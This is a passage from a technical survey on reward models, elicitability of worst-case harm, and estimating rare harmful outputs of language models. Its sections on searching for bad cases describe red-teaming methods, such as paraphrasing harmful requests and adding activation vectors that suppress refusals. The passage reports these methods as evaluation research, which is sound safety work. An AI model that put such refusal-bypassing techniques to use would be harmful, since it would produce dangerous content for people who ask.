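If a developer pools outcomes of A and C in any proportion, the worst case of the pool is 1,000,000. In general, the worst case of a mixture is the larger of the two worst cases. Brehmer and Strokorb call any quantity $T$ that behaves this way a *max-functional*:

$$T\big((1-\lambda)p_0+\lambda p_1\big)=\max\{T(p_0),T(p_1)\}\quad\text{for }0<\lambda<1.$$

If $p_0$ and $p_1$ both have worst-case harm $t$, so does every mixture of them. Worst-case harm therefore passes the mixture test, which requires only this. Bellini and Bignozzi showed that worst-case harm isn't elicitable, but only for losses that meet certain regularity conditions. Brehmer and Strokorb later proved it without those conditions.

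Suppose some loss $L$ did elicit worst-case harm. Take a distribution $p_0$ with worst case $x_0$ and a distribution $p_1$ with a larger worst case $x_1$. On the mixture $p_\lambda=(1-\lambda)p_0+\lambda p_1$, the expected losses of the reports $x_0$ and $x_1$ differ by

$$D(\lambda)=\mathbb{E}_{p_\lambda}\big[L(x_0,Y)-L(x_1,Y)\big]=(1-\lambda)D(0)+\lambda D(1).$$

At $\lambda=0$ the correct report is $x_0$, so $D(0)$ is negative. At $\lambda=1$ the correct report is $x_1$, so $D(1)$ is positive. Since $D$ is a straight line in $\lambda$, it equals zero at some $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, where the two reports have equal expected loss. But every mixture with $\lambda>0$ has worst case $x_1$, so $x_1$ should have a strictly lower expected loss than $x_0$ there. This is a contradiction, so no such loss exists.

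Penalizing underestimates more heavily moves the tie closer to zero but never removes it. Suppose harm is 100 with probability $\lambda$ and 2 otherwise, and squared error counts $w$ times as much when the report is too low. Reporting 2 then has an expected loss of $98^2w\lambda$, and reporting 100 has an expected loss of $98^2(1-\lambda)$. The two tie at $\lambda=1/(1+w)$. With a weight of a million, reporting 100 has the lower expected loss only if the disaster is more frequent than about one in a million.

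Making the ratio infinite doesn't work either. The pinball loss at level 1 is $y-r$ for an underestimate and zero for an overestimate. Every report at or above the worst case therefore has an expected loss of zero, so a report of a trillion scores as well as the correct one.

The same proof rules out a loss for the worst possible grade on a scale from 1 to 5, and for the yes/no question of whether harm above 50 can occur. The most likely grade does have a loss. That loss also has ties, but two grades tie only when they are equally likely, so both are correct, whereas worst-case harm has only one correct answer at the tie.

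### No finite list of reports

Brehmer and Strokorb also prove that worst-case harm has infinite elicitation complexity, under some conditions. Each of the $k$ reports in a list must be elicitable by itself and must change continuously as one distribution is gradually mixed into another. The possible lists must also fill some region of $k$-dimensional space, so that the reports can vary independently at least a little. Finally, the set of distributions must not include one with the largest worst case. This holds if every distribution has a finite worst case but there is no upper limit across the set.

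To see why, suppose a formula computes the worst case from such a list. As one distribution is mixed into another, the reports move continuously from one list to the other, while the worst case is the same for all the mixtures in between. By moving one report at a time, Brehmer and Strokorb show that the formula must give a single value $C$ throughout a small box of lists. Now take a distribution whose list lies inside the box, and mix in a small enough amount of any other distribution that the new list stays in the box. The mixture's worst case is still $C$, so the added distribution can't have a worst case above $C$. Since the added distribution was arbitrary, $C$ is the largest worst case of any distribution, which the last condition excludes.

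Without that condition, the worst case for a pass/fail outcome can be computed from one elicitable report, the failure probability $p$. If a failure counts as 1, the worst case is 1 whenever $p$ is positive, and 0 only when $p$ is exactly zero. This formula is useless in practice, because no trained network can distinguish a probability of zero from one in a trillion. Brehmer and Strokorb exclude such formulas with a stricter condition, that the possible lists of reports form an open set, so no report can be at the edge of its range. Every max-functional that isn't constant then has infinite complexity.

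The argument requires each report to be elicitable by itself, so it doesn't cover a quantile paired with its tail average, which isn't elicitable alone. Brehmer and Strokorb expect that a more technical argument could relax this requirement, but they don't give one.

Two-stage training, which works for the variance, also fails here. When the complexity is infinite, worst-case harm isn't elicitable even among distributions that share known values of the other reports, because the straight-line argument still applies within that group.

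### Tail indices

If harm has no upper limit, the worst case is infinite and gives no further information about the distribution. Extreme value theory, the statistics of rare large values, describes how fast the tail thins out. For many heavy-tailed distributions, the probability of harm above $x$ falls roughly like $x^{-a}$ when $x$ is large. The *extreme value index* is $1/a$, and a larger index means a heavier tail.

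This index is a max-functional too. Suppose 99% of prompts have a tail of $x^{-3}$ and 1% have a tail of $x^{-1.5}$. Above a harm of 1,000, the rare prompts account for more than 99% of cases, and their share approaches 100% as the threshold rises. The pooled data therefore have the index of the heavier tail, however few prompts it comes from. Brehmer and Strokorb show that any number that ranks distributions purely by the heaviness of their tails has this property. A standard measure of how readily two harms become extreme together also has it. No loss on single outcomes can therefore teach a reward model how dangerous its tail is in this sense.

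### Reporting the whole distribution

A reward model could output an entire distribution of harm, and a developer could read the maximum off it. Losses for whole distributions are called *proper scoring rules*, but they barely change with the part of the distribution that determines the maximum.

Write $S(q;p)$ for the expected score of a reported distribution $q$ when the true one is $p$, with lower scores better. Suppose the truth is $p_0$ and the model reports the mixture $p_\lambda$, which contains a trace of the more dangerous $p_1$. A proper score is lowest for the true distribution, so $S(p_\lambda;p_\lambda)\le S(p_0;p_\lambda)$. Both sides are linear in the true distribution, which gives

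$$(1-\lambda)S(p_\lambda;p_0)+\lambda S(p_\lambda;p_1)\le(1-\lambda)S(p_0;p_0)+\lambda S(p_0;p_1).$$

Since $S(p_\lambda;p_1)$ is at least $S(p_1;p_1)$, rearranging gives Brehmer and Strokorb's bound:

$$S(p_\lambda;p_0)-S(p_0;p_0)\le\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}\big(S(p_0;p_1)-S(p_1;p_1)\big).$$

As $\lambda$ shrinks, the cost of the wrong report goes to zero. The reported maximum stays at the maximum of $p_1$.

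Confusing Responses A and C puts the reported worst case off by 999,998 but adds almost nothing to the loss. The continuous ranked probability score, a common choice of loss, compares the reported probability that harm is at or below each level with 0 if the level is below the outcome and 1 otherwise, then adds up the squared differences over all levels. If A is the truth and the model reports C's distribution, the reported and true probabilities differ by one in a million at every level from 2 to 1,000,000. The expected extra loss is $(10^{-6})^2\times999{,}998$, or about 0.000001. Reporting A when C is the truth is the more worrying mistake, but it adds the same expected loss.

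Some proper scores are more sensitive to the difference between C and A. For example, C's mean is about 1 higher than A's, so squared error on the mean of the reported distribution gives an extra loss of about 1. If the chance of disaster is one in a billion, the extra loss falls to 0.000001, but the maximum stays the same.

The logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the outcome, can't teach worst-case harm either, even though it gives an infinite penalty to a model that assigned zero probability to something that occurs. A model trained on it learns to give every harm level some probability, so the maximum it reports is the top of the scale for every response. The score also barely penalizes underestimating a very small probability. If the true chance of disaster is one in a million and the model puts it at one in a trillion, the extra loss averages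 only 0.000013.

Giving more weight to errors in the tail doesn't change this. Taillardat and colleagues found the problem in weighted versions of the continuous ranked probability score, and Brehmer and Strokorb's bound extends it to all proper scores with finite expected values. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) proves that using a whole class of scoring rules together doesn't avoid the problem, and proposes a separate check on whether forecasts of extremes are reliable. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) describes adding a measure of this unreliability to the training score. That can improve forecasts of extremes that occur in the data, but it still can't reveal a harm that never occurs there.

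### Substitutes for the worst case

Brehmer and Strokorb remark that people often use max-functionals in applications only as a step toward something less extreme, such as a high quantile. A developer who gives up on the maximum has several substitutes, but each relies on an assumption that outcomes alone don't supply.

| Substitute | Result for response C | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Known bound on harm | the bound | something other than the data prevents larger harms |
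| Probability of harm above 1,000 | 0.000001 | harms above the threshold need no further ranking |
| Level exceeded once in 10 million outcomes | 1,000,000 | the data contain enough outcomes that rare |
| Extrapolation from the worst observed outcomes | 2, if the data contain no disaster | the tail continues the pattern of the data |
| Deliberate search | 1,000,000, if the search succeeds | the search can reach the bad cases |

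A bound has to come from how a system works. If software prevents an agent from spending more than $500, the financial loss can't exceed $500, whatever the agent does. A grading scale that stops at 100 doesn't bound harm, because it can give a serious injury and a thousand deaths the same top score. A real bound is also the same for every response it covers, so a policy can't learn from it which response is safer.

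A reward model with a single output can learn the exceedance probability or the quantile. Fissler and colleagues treat the worst case as the quantile at level 1. The pinball loss can teach the quantile at any lower level for all distributions with a finite mean, and Ziegel's general form of that loss with a bounded $g$ also works when the mean is infinite. If several outcomes per response are available, the expected worst of $n$ repeated outcomes is another finite substitute for the worst case.

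### How many harmless trials are enough

If each trial has a probability $p$ of disaster, $n$ independent trials are all harmless with probability $(1-p)^n$. To rule out $p$ at 95% confidence, this must be at most 0.05, which requires

$$n\ge\frac{\ln 20}{-\ln(1-p)}\approx\frac{3}{p}.$$

About 150 harmless trials would be enough for response B, which has a 2% chance of disaster, but C would take 3 million. Even then, the developer would have only an upper limit on the probability of disaster. Measuring C's rate with a standard error of a tenth of its value would take about $100/p$ trials, or 100 million.

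*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites an evaluation in which a version of OpenAI's o4-mini showed no misgrading in 2,800 runs. By this arithmetic, the rate could still be as high as about 0.11%. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model answering a million queries a day produces one harmful output a day on average, even if the chance of harm on each query is only one in a million.

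If harm can't exceed $M$ and $n$ trials were all harmless, the mean harm is at most about $3M/n$ at the same confidence. With a bound of 100 and 3,000 trials, this limit is 0.1. Without a known bound, unseen outcomes could add any amount to the mean.

All of this assumes that the trials are independent and resemble deployment. Three million trials on polite questions say little about hostile ones.

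### Extrapolating from near misses

Some harmless trials come closer to disaster than others, and extreme value theory can use that information. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) apply the theory to the probability that a given query makes a language model produce an unwanted output. They call this the elicitation probability, a term unrelated to elicitable quantities. A query that has produced only refusals so far may still have an elicitation probability of one in a thousand.

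Jones and colleagues convert each probability $p$ into a score $\psi=-\log(-\log p)$. For a wide range of distributions, the logarithm of the share of queries that score above $\psi$ is close to a straight line in $\psi$ when $\psi$ is high. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in a small evaluation set, then extend it to the one-in-$n$ query of a deployment with $n$ queries. Along this line, $-\ln p$ shrinks by a fixed factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. If it is 16 for the riskiest query in 100 and 8 for the riskiest in 1,000, the forecast is 4 for 10,000 and 2 for 100,000. The corresponding probabilities are about one in 9 million, one in 3,000, 1.8% and 13.5%. The method can therefore forecast routine failures in deployment from a small evaluation that had no failures.

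In the main experiment, a language model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues measured how likely four Anthropic models were to give a specific harmful answer. From 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others:

| | Extreme-value forecast | Log-normal forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
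| Share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

The log-normal forecast fits a normal distribution to all the scores, so the typical queries determine its tail. An average error of 1.7 powers of ten is still a factor of about 50, but 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000, 86% were.

The method forecasts a very high quantile, so it doesn't conflict with the impossibility results. But it has the same central difficulty, because mixing in a rare, more dangerous kind of query completely changes the tail and barely changes the evaluation set. Jones and colleagues drew the evaluation and deployment queries from the same source and tested deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the evaluation.

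Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the forecast on real user prompts that a dataset had marked as toxic. They measured the probability that a model's reply begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. They trace such errors to the assumptions that the line stays straight far beyond the data and that the evaluation set includes the kinds of input that cause the worst failures in deployment. If one prompt in a hundred million is dangerous, a million test prompts will probably include none, while ten billion deployment prompts will include about a hundred.

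Schwarzer and Niekum address this by changing the model instead of the forecast. They split a large set of training inputs into a small evaluation set and a large mock deployment, then fine-tune the model to reduce the forecast's error on the mock deployment. To stop the model from becoming predictable by becoming worse, they let the training lower risk scores but not raise them. In a game where a model must keep a password secret, the squared forecast error fell by a factor of about 60. On the toxic prompts, a version that changes the model as little as possible reduced the error by a median factor of 3.3. The training can correct only for dangerous inputs that the mock deployment contains, so inputs missing from this larger dataset remain a problem.

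Small changes to a query can matter as much as new kinds of query. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase 309 harmful requests 25 times each, with no attempt at trickery. For one request, about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the probability of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19%. The researchers then used 30% of the paraphrases to predict the worst case among the other 70%, and predicted it well. But this was an easy test, because the 70% that stood in for deployment was only about twice the size of the evaluation set and contained paraphrases of the same requests.

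### Searching for bad cases

A developer can estimate the rate of a rare failure by making it common and correcting for the change, a method called *importance sampling*. Suppose a developer can alter the process behind response C so that the share of runs ending in disaster rises from 0.000001 to half. Each disaster then counts as 0.000001/0.5 = 0.000002 of a disaster in the original process. If 500 of 1,000 altered runs end in disaster, the estimated rate is 500 × 0.000002/1,000 = 0.000001, which is correct. Sampling the original process 1,000 times would probably have found no disasters.

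Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared methods for estimating how often a random input makes a particular token the most likely next one. They used small language models with one, two or four layers. They chose tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, which they had measured with about 4.3 billion samples so that they could check the estimates. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times. Two forms of importance sampling, which both search for inputs that favor the token, did best. Methods that fit a distribution to the model's internal activations and extrapolate its tail did worse, but still better than direct sampling.

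Wu and Hilton are nevertheless interested in extrapolation, because searching for an input that produces a given output can fail completely. If a model computed a cryptographic hash of its input, nobody could find such an input, but it would be easy to estimate the output's probability by treating the hash as random.

Scoring such estimates raises the question of losses again. Wu and Hilton use the Itakura–Saito loss, which for a true probability $p$ and an estimate $q$ is

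$$\frac pq-\ln\frac pq-1.$$

If the truth is one in a million, an estimate 100 times too low has a loss of 94.4 and one 100 times too high has a loss of 3.6. An estimate of zero, which search methods often return, has an infinite loss. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a family of proper losses that stay finite at zero and let the developer set how much more to penalize underestimates. On Wu and Hilton's test data, changing this penalty reversed the ranking of two methods. When underestimates and overestimates were penalized roughly equally, Parulekar and Liu's own method did better on two of the three models and tied on the third. When underestimates were penalized heavily, Wu and Hilton's extrapolation method did better because it tends to guess too high. All these losses are lowest when the estimate equals the true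 probability, so the penalty wouldn't affect the ranking if either method were exact.

More recently, Angell and colleagues applied the same idea to complete responses from larger models. They add a vector to a model's internal activations that makes it less likely to refuse, then reweight the harmful answers it gives. This matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They also show that a single test can miss most of these failures. Llama 3.1 8B's single most likely response was harmful for 1.6% of 313 harmful requests, but the model gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them in 10,000 tries per request.

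Reichherzer and colleagues look for failures that safety training has made rare. They compare the model's word probabilities before and after that training, then shift them in the opposite direction until the failure is common. In one example, the model was meant to compare secret tokens safely, but it failed in 124 of 1,024 runs after this shift. They use the failures to measure how fast the rate falls as the shift weakens, and extrapolate to the model without the shift, alongside an importance-sampling estimate. In 37 of 41 tests, the method's estimate was within a factor of three of the directly measured rate. About 1,000 labelled runs were enough for rates down to one in 100,000, where direct measurement can take hundreds of thousands. The method depends on the slope staying roughly constant, and it can only find failures that the training made less frequent.

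Rare outputs can also differ in kind from ordinary ones, which makes any extrapolation less reliable. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) studied a small model trained on children's stories and looked for text that is very hard to read. Their search reached probabilities orders of magnitude lower than direct sampling did with the same number of generated tokens. Many of the most extreme texts were long repetitions of a single syllable, unlike anything in the training data, yet the model still gave them a high probability.

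A search that finds a failure proves that the worst case is at least that bad. Jones and colleagues note that a search may find nothing because it looked in the wrong place or stopped too early, so finding nothing doesn't rule out failures. They add that a search can also find failures too rare to ever occur in deployment, which is why the reweighting matters.

Reward models face a further obstacle. These experiments concern chance in the inputs or in the language model's own sampling, and a developer can manipulate both and compute the probabilities needed for the correction. But the harm that follows a fixed response depends on the people who read it and the systems that run it. A developer cannot make half of all readers misunderstand medical advice in order to estimate a misunderstanding rate of one in a million. A developer can search over inputs to code in a sandbox, or over simulated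 users, but the estimate is then only as accurate as the simulation.

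## A reward model's uncertainty about itself, and what repeated outcomes add

A reward model may estimate that a program has a 50% chance of failing. The program might depend on timing and fail in half of its runs, or it might always work or always fail, and the training data didn't show which. Statisticians call chance in the outcome *aleatoric uncertainty* and uncertainty from a lack of knowledge *epistemic uncertainty*. More training data can reduce only the epistemic part.

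Disagreement between human raters is another source of spread. If a developer picks one rater at random for each response, the model can't distinguish this disagreement from chance because its input doesn't identify the rater. More ratings give a better estimate of the disagreement but don't remove it.

Developers care about a reward model's epistemic uncertainty because training moves a policy toward high-scoring responses, and some unfamiliar responses score high only because the reward model is wrong about them.

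### Two coins

A fair coin lands heads half the time. A trick coin has either two heads or two tails, with equal probability. Tossing a thousand fair coins once each gives about 500 heads, and so does tossing a thousand trick coins once each. A single toss has the same distribution in both cases, so any report a model makes has the same expected loss, and no loss on single tosses can teach the model to tell the two kinds of coin apart. But two tosses of the same coin match half the time if it is fair and always if it is a trick coin.

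To express the difference, a model would have to report a *second-order distribution*, which assigns probabilities to the possible chances $p$ of heads. For the fair coin, all the probability is on $p=0.5$. For the trick coin, half is on 0 and half on 1. If the true second-order distribution is $Q$, with mean $m$, and the model reports $\hat Q$, the expected loss on a single toss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{p\sim Q}\,\mathbb{E}_{Y\sim p}\,L(\hat Q,Y)=(1-m)\,L(\hat Q,0)+m\,L(\hat Q,1).$$

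Only the mean of $Q$ appears on the right-hand side, so two second-order distributions with the same mean have the same best reports.

Extra outputs make the variance learnable, but they don't help here because a single toss has the same distribution for the fair coin and the trick coin.

### Losses for second-order reports

Several methods nevertheless train networks to output a second-order distribution directly, using one outcome per example. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) analyzed the losses these methods use.

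The simplest of these losses averages an ordinary loss over the reported distribution. With squared error, and a report $Q$ with mean $m$ and variance $v$, it equals

$$\mathbb{E}_{p\sim Q}(p-y)^2=(m-y)^2+v.$$

Any spread in the model's output distribution adds to the loss, as with squared error on a random draw, so the loss is lowest when the distribution has no spread. After 7 heads in 10 tosses, the model's output is a 0.7 chance of heads with complete certainty, the same as after 7,000 heads in 10,000 tosses. Bengs and colleagues show that this happens with any convex loss, including cross-entropy.

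The usual remedy is a penalty, of strength $\lambda$, on reports that differ from the uniform distribution. If the penalty applies to every toss and a fraction $f$ of the tosses were heads, the best report under squared error has density proportional to

$$e^{-(p-f)^2/\lambda}.$$

The reported standard deviation doesn't depend on the number of tosses. With $\lambda=0.02$ and $f$ near the middle of the range, it is about 0.1 whether the data contain ten tosses or ten million.

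Bengs and colleagues require a suitable loss to make the reported uncertainty shrink on average as data accumulate and to make the report converge to the true chance. They prove that a small enough $\lambda$ violates the first requirement and a large enough $\lambda$ violates the second, but concede that some values of $\lambda$ may lie between the two ranges. For squared error, the formula above rules out such values, because the report never narrows to a point at any $\lambda$ above zero.

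A penalty that applies once to the whole dataset works better, since the report then narrows as tosses accumulate. The paper's simulation results fit this version. But the amount of uncertainty reported still depends on $\lambda$. After ten tosses of a fair coin, the entropy of the report was 0 at $\lambda=0.00001$, 7.4 at $\lambda=0.1$ and 9.96 at $\lambda=10$, on a scale from 0 for complete certainty to 9.97 for a uniform distribution.

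With cross-entropy and $\lambda=1$, this procedure is ordinary Bayesian inference, and the penalty acts as the prior. After 7 heads in 10 tosses, a uniform prior gives an estimate of 0.67 with a standard deviation of 0.13. A prior concentrated around 0.5, with the weight of about 100 earlier tosses, gives an estimate of 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.05. Both results are correct given their priors, and we can't tell from the data which prior was right.

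Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, extended the negative result from particular losses to two broad classes of losses, for both categorical and numerical outcomes. The first class contains continuous losses that rank reports only by how much probability they give, on average, to the outcome that occurred. The second contains losses that sometimes favor a report giving that outcome less probability, which can happen when a loss strongly penalizes certainty. They note that the two classes don't cover every possible loss.

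Their theorem for the first class is too strong as stated. Squared error on the mean of $Q$ belongs to that class, and the true $Q$ minimizes its expected value. But every other distribution with the same mean also minimizes it, so this loss does not reward a model for reporting the right spread. The two-coin argument still shows, without a continuity condition, that no loss on single outcomes has the true second-order distribution as its only best report.

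Bengs and colleagues argue that the problem arises because a model would need to observe samples of the chance itself to learn a distribution over chances, but each input has only one true chance. They conclude that learning about epistemic uncertainty must be Bayesian and depend on a prior. That conclusion holds for a single input with a single outcome, but repeated outcomes across many inputs weaken it.

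### Several outcomes for one input

*Multi-observation losses* score one report against several independent outcomes of the same input. Casalaina-Martin and colleagues introduced the idea in *Multi-Observation Elicitation* (2017). The simplest example makes the variance learnable with a single output. If $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ are independent outcomes of one response, with variance $\sigma^2$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\tfrac12(Y_1-Y_2)^2\big]=\sigma^2,$$

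so squared error against half the squared difference elicits the variance. Two outcomes of response B, which has a 2% chance of harm 100, differ with probability 2 × 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0392, and half the squared difference is then 5,000, which gives an average of 196.

The mixture test doesn't rule this out, because its proof requires the expected loss to be linear in the outcome distribution. That isn't true with two independent draws, since draws from a mixture sometimes come from different components. The certain harms 0 and 10 each have variance 0, but two draws from their even mixture differ half the time, which gives the correct variance of 25.

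Han, Wang and Wu (2025), in *Higher-order Gini indices*, apply the idea to measures of inequality. The *Gini deviation* is half the average distance between two draws, and their higher-order versions use the range of $n$ draws. They also discuss a risk measure that equals the expected worst of $n$ outcomes. A model can learn it from squared error against the largest of the $n$ outcomes. Response A, which always causes harm 2, is again the comparison:

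| Quantity | Outcomes per response | Target for squared error | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | 2 | $\tfrac12(y_1-y_2)^2$ | 0 | 196 |
| Gini deviation | 2 | $\tfrac12\lvert y_1-y_2\rvert$ | 0 | 1.96 |
| Expected worst of 2 | 2 | $\max(y_1,y_2)$ | 2 | 3.96 |
| Expected worst of 10 | 10 | $\max(y_1,\dots,y_{10})$ | 2 | 18.3 |
| Expected worst of 100 | 100 | $\max(y_1,\dots,y_{100})$ | 2 | 86.7 |

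The expected worst of $n$ outcomes is a coherent risk measure, and it suits safety better than most quantities one output can learn from single outcomes. It is also a distorted average with $h(p)=1-(1-p)^n$, which gives rare harms extra weight. With single outcomes, the mean and quantiles are the only distorted averages that pass the mixture test. Han and colleagues prove that $n$ outcomes are enough to learn any distorted average whose $h$ is a polynomial of degree $n$ or less. The square-root distortion isn't a polynomial, and every polynomial gives sufficiently rare harms too little weight by comparison.

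Repeated outcomes don't make rare disasters easier to find. About 96% of pairs from response B contain two equal outcomes, nearly always two harmless ones, so an estimate of B's variance from a small sample of pairs may be zero.

### Separating chance from ignorance

Multi-observation losses give the right variance for an input that the network can distinguish from others. If the network can't distinguish several inputs, repeated outcomes and single outcomes give different variances. Suppose half of the inputs in such a group always cause harm 0 and the other half always cause harm 10. Two outcomes of the same input always match, so the network learns a variance of 0 from the pair loss. If it instead learns a mean and a second moment from single outcomes, the resulting variance is 25.

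Both numbers are correct answers to different questions. The 0 is the average variance within an input, which measures chance. The 25 is the variance of the next outcome as far as the network can predict it. In general,

$$\text{total variance}=\text{average variance within inputs}+\text{variance of the mean between inputs}.$$

The last term measures uncertainty that comes from the network itself, since a network that could distinguish the inputs would reduce it to zero. A developer who wants to penalize risk should therefore not simply replace the total variance with the output of a pair loss, because that would leave out all the risk that comes from confusing inputs.

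A model can also learn the ignorance term directly from pairs. The average product of two outcomes of the same input, minus the square of the overall mean, equals the variance of the mean between inputs. If heads count as 1 and tails as 0, this is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 for trick coins and 0.25 − 0.25 = 0 for fair coins. The model needs one output for the mean and another for the product, and both can be trained with squared error.

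Another method, from *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson et al., 2024), is to train a model to predict pairs of outcomes for the same input. After one head, the chance of a second is still 50% for a fair coin but 100% for a coin that always lands heads. If a model already has the right odds for an input, seeing one outcome shouldn't change its prediction of the next, so a large change is a sign that its original odds were wrong.

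*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) shows how to test a model's reported uncertainty against data. It divides inputs into groups and checks whether the second-order distribution that the model reports for each group matches the true mixture of outcome distributions within it. Each input has only one true chance of failure, but the spread of these chances across a group provides a ground truth for the model's ignorance. The chances can't be observed directly, so the method uses *k-snapshots*, which are sets of $k$ independent outcomes for the same input, and checks the model's predictions of whole snapshots.

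From $k$ pass/fail runs per program, we can learn only the averages of $p, p^2, \dots, p^k$ over the group, where $p$ is a program's probability of failing. Suppose half the programs in one group fail 25% of the time and half fail 75% of the time. In a second group, three quarters fail half the time, one eighth never fail, and one eighth always fail. Two or three runs per program can't distinguish these groups. Four runs of the same program all agree 32.0% of the time in the first group and 34.4% in the second, so telling the groups apart takes at least four runs per program and a large sample.

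This kind of calibration also depends on the groups used and on the inputs that supplied the snapshots. A model that ignored its input and reported the same mixture for every program could still count as calibrated. Snapshots of familiar prompts don't test calibration on unfamiliar ones, where a developer most needs a warning. Methods for estimating epistemic uncertainty also remain in dispute. *Can we trust our models?* (2026), on calibration for second-order classifiers, cites a February 2026 position paper in which Waegeman and two co-authors call such methods "fundamentally incomplete".

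### When a second outcome is a repeat

The theory needs outcomes that are independent once the prompt and response are fixed, and that follow the same distribution as in deployment. What a developer learns from a pair depends on what changes between the two outcomes:

| Source of the second outcome | What differences between the two outcomes reflect |
|---|---|
| Rerun of the code with a new random seed | chance in the execution |
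| Rerun with the same seed | nothing, if the seed controls all the randomness |
| The same rater, asked again | the rater's inconsistency, less whatever the rater remembers |
| A different rater | inconsistency and disagreement between raters |
| A different reader of the same advice | how effects vary between readers |
| A new response to the same prompt | variation between responses as well as outcomes |

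When two outcomes share circumstances, the resulting correlation can be mistaken for the model's ignorance. If the outcomes have correlation $c$, half their squared difference averages $(1-c)\sigma^2$ instead of $\sigma^2$. With a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because one server outage affects both runs, response B would appear to have a variance of 98 instead of 196. The average product would then include the missing 98 as if it were the model's ignorance. In the extreme case, a simulated fair coin that always reuses its random seed gives two matching tosses every time, exactly as a trick coin does.

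If a grader model misreads a sentence the same way on every run, its grades will agree but be wrong. Repeated runs can't reveal this shared bias because they measure only the spread of the recorded scores.

Most datasets contain no repeated outcomes. Bengs and colleagues point out that machine learning usually handles this by assuming that similar inputs have similar outcome distributions. That is reasonable for estimating a mean, but a difference in outcomes between two similar prompts mixes chance with real differences between the prompts, which repeats are supposed to separate. Collecting a second label for one response also uses budget that could be spent on a first label for another.

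### Ensembles and Bayesian heads

When each example has only one label, developers most often estimate a reward model's uncertainty about its own scores with an *ensemble*, a set of reward models that differ in their random starting weights and sometimes in their training data. They use the spread of the models' scores as the estimate.

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, found that this spread predicted error poorly. They trained ensembles on human comparisons of summaries, starting each member from the same pretrained language model with a new random final layer. To measure error exactly, they generated labels from a reward model trained on the full dataset, which gave them the true probability of each choice. The rank correlation between the ensemble's disagreement and its error was at most 0.36. In a separate test, they used the ensemble to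 select 4,096 comparisons from a human-labeled dataset, and training on these improved it no more than training on a random selection. The ensemble's average predictions were still well calibrated. They suspect that members starting from one pretrained model are too similar to disagree where they should.

Some disagreement between reward models is also meaningless, because comparisons fix only score differences, so each model can shift all its scores up or down. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings. On a scale from 1 to 20, the variance of the ten scores for a response averaged 4.71 on reasoning prompts, but the variance of the score difference between the better and the worse response averaged only 0.09. Most of the apparent uncertainty on these prompts therefore came from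 such shifts. On ordinary chat prompts the two figures were 4.22 and 2.37, so more of the disagreement was real.

*RewardUQ* (2026) compares four methods under the same conditions:

| Method | What produces the spread |
|---|---|
| 20 small output networks on a frozen language model | random starting weights |
| 8 adapters, small sets of extra weights throughout the language model | random starting weights |
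| Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network | 20 random selections |
| Bayesian linear head on a frozen language model | a prior on the weights |

The study used language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, or up to 4 billion for adapters and dropout. It trained them on three preference datasets with about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons, and tested them on RewardBench. Each method gives each response a score with an interval around it, and a prediction counts as confident if the two responses' intervals don't overlap. The main ranking rewards confident correct predictions and penalizes confident wrong ones.

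No method was consistently best. The Bayesian head ranked highest in most settings but did worse than the 20 small networks on one dataset. The choice of starting model mattered more. Methods that kept the language model frozen gained most when other developers had already trained that model as a reward model. Calibration was similar across methods, with errors typically below 0.10 for predicted probabilities and below 0.04 for interval bounds. But the error for bounds counts only violations, so an interval from 0 to 1 would have no error. The study didn't train any policies, so it doesn't show whether the intervals are good enough to prevent a policy from exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

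The Bayesian head shows most clearly where such estimates come from. If $z$ is the frozen model's internal representation of a prompt and response, the reported uncertainty is

$$u=\sqrt{z^\top H^{-1}z},\qquad H=\sum (z^+-z^-)(z^+-z^-)^\top+\lambda I,$$

where the sum runs over training comparisons, $z^+$ and $z^-$ represent the preferred and rejected responses, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the prior. Swapping $z^+$ and $z^-$ leaves $H$ unchanged. If every annotator had made the opposite choice, the scores would reverse but the reported uncertainty would be the same. It measures how much the training data varied in the direction of $z$, and not how the choices turned out.

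In a direction where the training data didn't vary, the uncertainty $u$ is the length of $z$ divided by $\sqrt\lambda$. The researchers tried values of $\lambda$ from 0.001 to 0.1, and across that range $u$ changes by a factor of 10. They chose $\lambda$ and similar settings using about 1,000 held-out comparisons. This can correct intervals that are too wide or too narrow on average, but only for prompts like the held-out ones.

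An ensemble has no explicit prior over scores, but it depends on similar choices by the developer. Each member minimizes its own loss, and no term compares the members' spread with their actual error. With unlimited data and sufficiently flexible networks, all members would learn the same score differences on familiar inputs. They disagree because data is limited and their starting weights are random. *RewardUQ* preserves some of this disagreement by penalizing movement away from the starting weights, and the developer chooses the strength of that penalty.

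### Training a policy with estimated uncertainty

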